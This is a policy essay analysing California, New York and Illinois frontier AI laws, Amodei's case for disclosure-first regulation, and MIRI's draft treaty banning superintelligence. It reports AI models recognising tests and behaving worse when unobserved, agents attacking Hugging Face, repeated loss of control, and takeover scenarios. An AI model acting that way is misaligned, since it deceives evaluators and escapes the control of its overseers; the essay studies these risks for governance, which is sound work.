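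When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, he said it built on the "trust, but verify" approach of an expert group that Newsom had convened (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Legislators then removed the audits, which left the state with few ways to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that violations will come to light only through the press, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying.

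The new whistleblower protections are also narrow. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes late amendments that reduced the number of people the law protects. The final version covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

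### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law closely tracks California's. The amendments replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One difference that could become important is that New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so officials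 there may be able to tighten the requirements without a new statute.

The original New York bill also required audits, but legislators dropped them after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

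| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
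| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |

The New York signing dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois fines and starting dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

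Only California's law was in force in early December 2026, and Congress could still displace all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under that draft, a state might lose a disclosure rule but gain much stronger federal regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

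### Amodei's argument from uncertainty

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working at many times human speed. In January 2026 he thought this could be one or two years away. He argues that such a country would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and explains why it might. An AI might extend a moral idea too far and decide that humans deserve extermination for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the remedies more notable than the warnings.

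For this danger, Amodei wanted legislation that begins with transparency. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows yet whether AI systems will turn against people. The danger is real, but disaster is neither inevitable nor what happens by default.
2. Anthropic can choose to pay heavily to reduce a risk it finds credible. A law forces costs on companies that do not believe in the risk, and there is some chance that they are right.
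3. If legislators write detailed rules before they know what form the danger will take, they will probably aim at the wrong things. The rules will waste effort, look silly and provoke a backlash against better ones.
4. Disclosure costs little and will show how likely and how severe the danger is.
5. Legislators should therefore start with disclosure, and pass stronger, well-aimed rules if the evidence calls for them.

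This is what he means by intervening "as surgically as possible". He accepts that much more significant action may eventually be needed, and writes that "if truly strong evidence of risks emerges, then rules should be proportionately strong". He also says the search for evidence must be honest, so that it can show a lack of danger if there is none.

His support for the third step comes partly from Anthropic's experience with its own scaling policy, where it was easy to draw lines that seemed important beforehand but turned out to be silly. In a later essay he adds that requirements of very little value could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

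The second step has a gap. Amodei is right that regulation imposes burdens on people who have not agreed to them, but building the model also exposes people to a risk of extinction without their agreement, including people who have never heard of superintelligence. If it matters that sceptical companies did not consent to a rule, it should also matter that the public did not consent to this risk.

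Amodei answers part of the worry about cost by writing that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply at all to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A commentary in Lawfare objects that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them. Amodei's statement is not quite accurate for SB 53, which requires any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But few startups can afford a training run of that size, and the civil penalties clause names only large developers. Any burden on small firms is more likely to be indirect, for example because a large customer wants similar paperwork from its suppliers.

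### The charge of false balance

Amodei places his view between the claim that AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted and the claim that training will inevitably make powerful systems seize control, both of which he considers mistaken. He associates the second with "doomerism", which he describes as a quasi-religious way of thinking. He also complains that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

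Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay good in many respects but accused Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism" that narrows the range of actions people will consider. The criticism is fair about the word "inevitably", because even MIRI thinks an aggressive policy response could still avert extinction, and rejecting inevitability does not answer somebody who puts the risk at 90% or 50%. Amodei also rejects the view that misalignment is probable from first principles, arguing that AI models turn out to be psychologically messy, with many humanlike motives, and do not pursue a single goal in the way the theory assumes. This is a serious reply, though he admits that the messiness should make people more worried about behaviour nobody has foreseen.

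Amodei also calls it absurd to dismiss the danger, as he says many American policymakers do. But his two criticisms affect policy differently. The sceptics can accept a mild disclosure rule without giving up much, whereas people who want a halt have one of the industry's best-known figures calling their demand extreme. Amodei later wrote that disclosure had "felt like all that was possible". His own remarks may have helped to limit what was possible, although the companies that lobbied against every stronger bill did more.

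### A one-in-four chance and a million-dollar fine

In January, Amodei called misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", without giving a number, and wrote that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". In 2025, when he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going really, really badly, Anthropic was supporting a law with a maximum fine of $1 million.

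UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* asks whether such hedging is scientific humility or a calculated attempt to play down the danger. The wording does not settle which it is. Three to one in favour would be good odds in an ordinary bet, so the January essay is consistent with the earlier figure. But a reader who saw only the essay would probably guess a much lower figure.

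Besides disclosure laws, Amodei called in January for denying advanced chips to authoritarian countries, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could "spend" on building more carefully. He called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue. This second reason for modest rules does not depend on uncertainty about the danger, since someone sure of disaster could still think a halt unenforceable. But it gives no reason to prefer a disclosure rule to, say, compulsory safety tests for American companies.

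For that he needs the argument from uncertainty, and its strength depends on how likely the evidence is to arrive in time. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a law prevents it, and count the catastrophe as a loss of 100. (All the numbers here except the 25% are invented.) A strict law passed today costs 3 whether or not the danger is real. Because nobody knows what to aim at, it prevents only half the loss. A law passed after the evidence has arrived prevents 80% of the loss, and nobody has to pay for it if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Write w for the chance that, if the danger is real, the evidence appears and the law passes before the catastrophe. The expected benefits are

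strict law now: 0.25 × 50 − 3 = 9.5

disclosure first: w × 0.25 × (80 − 3) = 19.25 × w

Waiting is better if w exceeds about 49%. That threshold falls to about 26% if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and rises to about 61% if it is 90%. Amodei is therefore right that uncertainty favours starting with less. But the example also makes waiting look better than it should, because it assumes that legislators could never improve the strict law after passing it.

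Amodei's own timetable suggests that w is not very high. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, and later that year he wrote that Congress can take several years to act. States can be quicker. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it less than nine months later. But New York's law takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, and the Illinois audit requirement begins in January 2028, at the end of Amodei's one-to-two-year range.

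### The rules he proposes now

Later in 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that disclosure had been the right approach in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Evidence from disclosure could then help legislators to write well-aimed laws. He now thought the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. Anthropic's proposal has these parts:

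- Independent testers examine every model above a threshold of computing power, for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This belongs on the second rung of the ladder of demands, outside audits, but is stricter than the Illinois law because the testers assess the danger itself.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. This is close to the fourth rung, licensing.
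- The testers work either for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers protect their weights to a strong standard, regularly hire people to attack their systems, and work with the government against major threats. The ladder has no rung for this, which is a safety duty that leaves companies free to build.
- Developers promptly report safety incidents in the four areas. This is the first rung, disclosure.

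The list does not include liability for harm, a pause or a treaty ban, though by the autumn Amodei was also calling for a slowdown. The power to block applies to deployment, so a company could apparently still train a dangerous model and use it internally. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei does not claim these rules are enough to prevent extinction. He compares today's AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people. If future systems look more like nuclear material, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", he thinks governments may need more aggressive measures, perhaps relatively soon. By his own account, the new demand is proportionate to a smaller danger than the one he described in January, and he is again putting off stronger demands until that danger is clearer.

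The new position is harder to explain by self-interest than the old one. Quartz wrote that the January essay read like "a positioning statement" from a man who was helping to lead the gold rush he deplored. Support for disclosure rules does little to rebut this. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little new of Anthropic and imposed the same habits on less open rivals. Supporting the Illinois audits meant accepting a slightly greater burden. Asking for a power to block releases is better evidence of sincerity, because that power would put Anthropic's own revenue at risk. The evidence would be stronger still if such a rule had already blocked an Anthropic release, and a cynic can reply that Anthropic expects to pass the tests more easily than its competitors.

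### What would count as enough evidence

In January Amodei asked for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write rules that might work, but he did not say what finding would meet this standard or who would judge it. An argument for waiting should specify both. The scaling policies were an attempt to set such triggers in advance. His complaint about lines that look silly in retrospect explains why he was reluctant to do so again, but without a trigger, anybody who dislikes regulation can always reply that the evidence is not strong enough yet.

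A disclosure could reveal several things that ought to be enough to justify stricter rules. Independent testers might confirm that a model gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. A company might find that a model had deceived its makers during ordinary work, or might repeatedly lose control of its systems. Evidence about loss of control, which matters most for extinction, is especially hard to get. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, could recognise some tests as tests, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it. A company could therefore publish reassuring results in good faith about a dangerous model. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, asked how Amodei could ever find evidence strong enough to make China stop, and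 pointed out that evidence of misalignment may not exist until somebody has built a misaligned model.

Legislators would make the decision, but SB 53 guarantees them little information. The public can read the frameworks and the summaries of tests. Incident reports and assessments of internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature but do not have to. Otherwise, legislators receive an anonymized summary once a year, beginning in January 2027. Another department reviews the law each year, but only to recommend changes to the definitions of the models and developers it covers.

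### Whether the sequence worked

On a favourable reading, events in 2026 went as Amodei had planned. Evidence of danger appeared and he asked for stronger rules, as he had said he would. Legislators also moved toward stronger rules. On 30 September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups it with another new auditing law, AB 1405. In late October an Assembly committee held a hearing on the results of SB 53, and its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Anthropic had written to Newsom that month, saying that courts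 should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks.

However, the disclosure laws supplied little of the evidence. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws, he writes, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He does not credit any law with revealing that ability, and two of the three laws he had supported were not yet in force. The example was also evidence only about cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow soon and thought serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind", yet he now proposes binding rules for all three. This is sensible, because waiting for equally good evidence of an AI takeover would be reckless, but it departs from the principle that each rule should follow evidence of the danger it addresses.

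The attack on Hugging Face is a worse result for the laws. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so the law does little about a developer that isn't looking for them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators the details. The state obtained that number through its own investigation, and the complaint's caption cites unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. If a disclosure law is meant to reveal such events before they become disasters, SB 53 was too limited to do that.

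SB 1047 would have come closer, because it would have required developers to report incidents even if no one had been hurt. Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake. But the governor had vetoed the broader bill, so the narrower one may have been the most he would sign, even if it was too small a first step to do its job.

SB 53 did help indirectly, because it gave legislators an occasion to question the companies and its failure in July was easy to describe. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted a narrow definition of the incidents that would count, based on models that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Amending a statute after an embarrassing gap is probably easier than passing a new one, so the law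 may have sped up its own replacement, though it didn't supply the evidence its defenders had promised.

In his later essay, Amodei defends the first step in two ways. He says that disclosure was the right policy while the risks were unclear, and also that measures of this kind "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Both can be true, but the first implies that he would have declined a stronger law in 2025 even if legislators had offered it, and the second that he might have accepted it gladly. In January he had called limited rules the most constructive thing to advocate, and added that there was a decent chance of needing much more later. He said that disclosure was not enough only when he was ready to ask for more, although it would have been useful for legislators to know this when they were deciding how to vote in 2025.

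## The proposed treaty against superintelligence

Amodei's binding rules stop short of a treaty ban. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is detailed enough to show what a demand on the scale of an extinction warning would involve. They write that it would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it immediately. By their account, it would therefore remove most of the danger, which makes it a proportionate demand.

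The draft grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book ends by calling for an international ban but leaves the details to an online supplement. There, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposed a new international agency with a fifteen-seat council that would decide most things by majority vote. The November version instead gives most of the power to the United States and China.

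### The ban and the limits on training

Article I bars members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to, and requires them to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress is safe, members must also forbid work that "materially advances" towards it. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

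The limits count the arithmetical operations used in training, as the Californian bills do:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and may monitor |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

The draft bans training altogether at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so the draft would have outlawed the training of models that people were already using. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They think a limit that is too high could be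 fatal, while one that is too low would mean losing some useful software. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and let officials examine its data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods from an approved list. A company in either country would therefore need the other country's permission to train a mid-sized model.

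### Control of the chips

A training run is hard to detect from outside, but the chips it uses are expensive and specialised, and they give off a lot of heat. The draft measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep that hardware in a declared facility open to inspectors. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, compares this amount of computing power to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

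The sixteen-chip threshold follows from the limits on training. Under realistic but favourable conditions, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so an owner below the threshold would find it impractical to break the ban. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips could break it in under three hours, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of large sites.

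Inspectors could use cameras, measure the power supply, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs far more communication between chips than running a finished one does. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. Companies would still own their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they were.

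The draft also covers new chips, whose production depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

The timetable is less convincing. Article V gives members 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the threshold, but according to an appendix, the smallest are expected to take two years. A hidden cluster of a hundred H100s could complete a training run of the banned size in about four months.

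### Restrictions on research

Chip controls would weaken if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train AI models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the treaty would let anyone train a model of that size without permission. A December 2025 post from MIRI suggested that the improvement might be sixtyfold a year, in which case the same drop would take less than fourteen months.

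The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered machines, and faster AI chips and how to make them. Officials would supervise some of this work and ban the rest, and members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Inspectors would interview people who used to work in restricted fields and track their employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to building the most advanced models.

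Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea". Such restrictions have precedents, though. An American law of 1946 made certain information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even a private citizen. An international centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. But a small group with an idea is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers could pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary computers. If it worked, the controls on AI chips would achieve little.

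### Who would govern and enforce it

The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body would run the inspections. In an emergency, it could immediately change the training limits for thirty days, after which the change would need the council's approval. Other countries could join the agreement without gaining a vote on the council.

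A member that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own sites. In the earlier draft, a majority of the fifteen-seat council would have been enough. The change makes the agreement easier for a great power to obstruct, though probably also easier for one to sign. Scher and colleagues also rely on the two countries' separate intelligence efforts to detect cheating, and on asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

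A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the council found against it, the council could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

Article XII, the most far-reaching, lets any member act against a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME had already proposed airstrikes of this kind. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, limit harm to civilians, and end the operation once the threat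 is gone. It may not occupy territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack only afterwards.

A country could leave the treaty on a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining members could still attack it if it later worked on superintelligence.

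### What stays legal

Most people would notice little change on the day the agreement took effect. Companies could keep running their existing chatbots and training small models. Officials could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools even from the 10^24 limit. Factories could keep making AI chips, and people could keep their gaming computers. The main loss would be the next generation of general-purpose models and any good they might have done. Scher and colleagues also list as drawbacks the end of the American lead in AI, the risk that inspections would leak secrets, and losses to industry and financial markets.

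The permission to keep running existing models depends on how capable they are. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much just by running, so inspectors could focus on training. They warned that more capable models would also need controls on use, which would be more invasive. By that reasoning, an agreement signed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably need those controls.

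### The case for asking so much

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from May of that year, treat loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think it would probably lead to extinction. They compare four ways in which governments might respond:

- An internationally agreed halt
- An American government project to build superintelligence first
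- Private development with light regulation, roughly the situation at the time
- A standoff in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects

MIRI's team rates the risk of losing control as low under the halt, middling under the standoff and high under the other two. These ratings come from people who already favour a halt, but they explain why the team does not regard a disclosure rule as a cautious compromise. The team classes such a rule as light regulation, which it calls "extremely unsafe".

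Scher and colleagues make a case for the agreement that doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty of extinction. They note that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and argue that this would be enough. Governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

They also argue that smaller measures would not prevent the last step. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) writes that blocking one coal power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but if governments closed down 5% of AI research, the same number of people would die, only a little later. National rules would not be enough either, because a superintelligence built abroad would be just as deadly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese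 company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

Delay also makes a ban harder to enforce, as chips spread and governments have time to build secret data centres. In its online supplement, MIRI therefore advises against beginning with smaller steps that would only keep open the option of a halt. Yet in May 2025 Barnett and Scher, speaking for their own team rather than for MIRI as a whole, had mainly asked for such an option. Because there was not enough political will for a halt, they wanted governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development if they later chose to. The November report also includes a possible path that begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information between the United States and China, although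 Scher and colleagues call it hypothetical and do not recommend it. So even a group that wants a worldwide ban can imagine reaching it through something like disclosure, though unlike Amodei in January 2026, it states its goal at the outset.

Arms control shows that hostile states can accept close inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty in 1991. It took effect in 1994, with Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, and inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These examples suggest that inspections under the proposed treaty could work. They are weaker evidence that governments would agree to them, because a limit on warheads saves money, whereas a limit on AI would require members to give up a technology they expect to make them rich.

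### Why name extinction at all

In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons against asking for limits on AI while talking only about jobs, deepfakes or terrorism. Doing so is dishonest, and people are good at noticing, because arguments about a problem the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong. It is probably unnecessary, since officials have responded better to frank talk about superintelligence than to milder topics. Solving the milder problems would not prevent superintelligence. And there may not be time to spend many years leading people to the real subject.

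The first reason is the same mismatch charge, applied to the warning instead of the demand. The second relies mostly on private conversations and on praise for the book from former officials. One of them, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, remained sceptical of the warning that AI was heading towards extinction, yet thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration. But people who agree to praise a book are likely to be more sympathetic to it than other officials.

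MIRI has acknowledged that the political will for a treaty did not yet exist. Scher and colleagues wrote this in November 2025 and repeated it when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals. It distinguishes bills that could pass sooner, as stepping stones, from proposals that would address the core problem, and acknowledges that MIRI has much more to offer of the second kind. Some legislators have since backed a ban. An October 2026 memo from MIRI collects statements in which Chinese officials and other prominent figures show interest in global AI governance, though a government that is willing to discuss AI may not be willing to halt it.

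MIRI argues that publishing is still worthwhile because political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss, and leaders would then need a text. This is a good reason to write a treaty, but it does not settle what a campaigner should ask for in the meantime.

### Which reasons survive at 10%

Several reviewers, including Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, did not think the book had proved its thesis. A reader who agrees with Kraus may still put the risk at 10%, which Scher and colleagues say is enough. A commenter, apparently the philosopher William MacAskill, disputed this kind of argument in the discussion of *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He pointed out that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He wrote that someone could consistently believe both that the risk is 10% and that only a global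 moratorium would reduce it, but that he did not know anybody who did.

How much audits would help depends on what the 10% means. It might mean one chance in ten that MIRI is right and superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In that case audits would help little, because the developers would not know how to fix what the auditors found. Or it might mean that the methods basically work but a careless company could still cause a disaster, in which case audits might prevent most of the danger.

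As a hypothetical example, suppose two people would both answer "10%" in a survey about the risk. They agree that the treaty would cut it to 2%, but with drawbacks as bad as another 3 percentage points of risk, for a total of 5. One thinks audits would cut the risk only to 9%, so that person should clearly prefer the treaty. The other should prefer audits, because they think audits would cut the risk to 3% with almost no drawbacks.

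So the claim that a 10% risk is intolerable still holds, but it supports this treaty only if less drastic measures would fail. The claim that smaller rules cannot stop the last step assumes that nobody can make superintelligence safe by being careful, so it depends less on how likely extinction is than on why it might happen. The worry about time applies at either probability if the danger is near, and the precedents apply at both because they concern only whether states can verify a ban. Soares's point about honesty holds at any probability, but someone who puts the risk at 10% may sincerely think bioterrorism is just as urgent, and can talk about it without hiding anything.

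The halt's length and enforcement are harder to justify at a 10% chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, but concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely would have more reason to settle for the shorter pause. They would also need to be more careful about bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre than someone who expects everyone to die if the data centre survives.

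### Does it sound too extreme?

Demanding a treaty made Yudkowsky and Soares more credible to at least one reader, though people worried about the Overton window expect such a demand to discredit those who make it. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by somebody with a background in social science and national security who had suspected that talk of extinction served the AI companies' commercial interests. The reviewer found the two entirely sincere, and "much more convincing" because their proposal threatened the companies' profits. The book moved the reviewer from thinking the danger far-fetched to being unsure. Defenders of large demands hope for this effect, but the reviewer is only one person and already read blogs close to the subject.

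Other critics argue that the demand is too mild for the belief, since someone who really expected extinction would resort to violence. Yudkowsky answers that violence by individuals would not work, because other companies would buy the same chips and other researchers would make the same discoveries. He uses the example of a parent whose child has cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". He distinguishes such violence from a law that applies everywhere and that people can avoid breaking.

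This is a strong reply to the mismatch charge in general, because a belief gives someone reason to do only what might help. It also applies to people who share Yudkowsky's fears but work on an audit law because they think nobody would sign his treaty. He would say that the audit law is useless too, but disagreeing about what works gives neither side reason to doubt the other's sincerity.

### War and tyranny

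Under Article XII, countries would accept in advance that one of them may bomb another. Yudkowsky thinks that spelling this out makes war less likely. He cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite warnings for weakness, and believes that Saddam Hussein misread the United States in a similar way before invading Kuwait. In Yudkowsky's example, North Korea builds a secret data centre with stolen chips. He thinks the great powers should tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons if it is not shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but would accept that risk.

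Clear threats may well prevent misunderstandings about what a country will do, but they help less when countries disagree about the facts. Under the draft, a member decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterward. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and a hidden training project may be harder to confirm than a weapons factory. The council also could not condemn an attack by the United States or China without the attacker's own vote. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, so it is better to write down the limits. That is reasonable, although a government that wanted to attack for other reasons could use a written right to strike first as a pretext.

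They accept that a government could abuse powers to monitor data centres and track researchers, and they propose to limit those powers by defining them narrowly and sharing control among countries. But they argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because a company that managed to control a superintelligence might leave one to ten people with unrivalled power. This argument is aimed at readers who doubt the extinction warning, since it applies only if the superintelligence does not kill its makers. It is also stronger than Barnett and Scher's view in May, when they rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or some other bad lock-in as "mid" for both the halt and lightly regulated private development.

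### How the halt would end

Barnett and Scher listed "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. They wanted to buy time first, and largely left how to resume development for later. The November report suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving alignment problems, and wide agreement that their methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse. A single, internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously.

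It is hard to see how anyone could meet the condition about superintelligence without building a superintelligence. Researchers could succeed with weaker systems for years and still not know whether their methods would work on a much stronger one, which is why MIRI wanted a halt. Either of the two council members could also block any relaxation, so the halt might continue after the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues would probably accept that risk, since they think lifting the halt too early would be irreversible.

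Some researchers expect AI to solve alignment, which would allow a much shorter pause. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be too weak to do this quickly, and that any system capable enough might already be dangerous. They conclude that nobody should be confident in the plan, not that it would fail.

### Would states cheat?

Some states would probably refuse to join the treaty or would break it. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined it, left and tested a bomb. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned one. Similar failures would matter more under MIRI's proposed treaty, because a nuclear treaty can fail a few times and still do a great deal of good, whereas Scher and colleagues compare a single rogue superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange.

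They explain fairly well how large projects could be detected. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and they think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are much less confident about finding clusters of a few hundred, and they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A government would risk discovery if it gathered enough of those chips in one place. If it scattered them, it would need the distributed training methods that the draft forbids anyone to develop.

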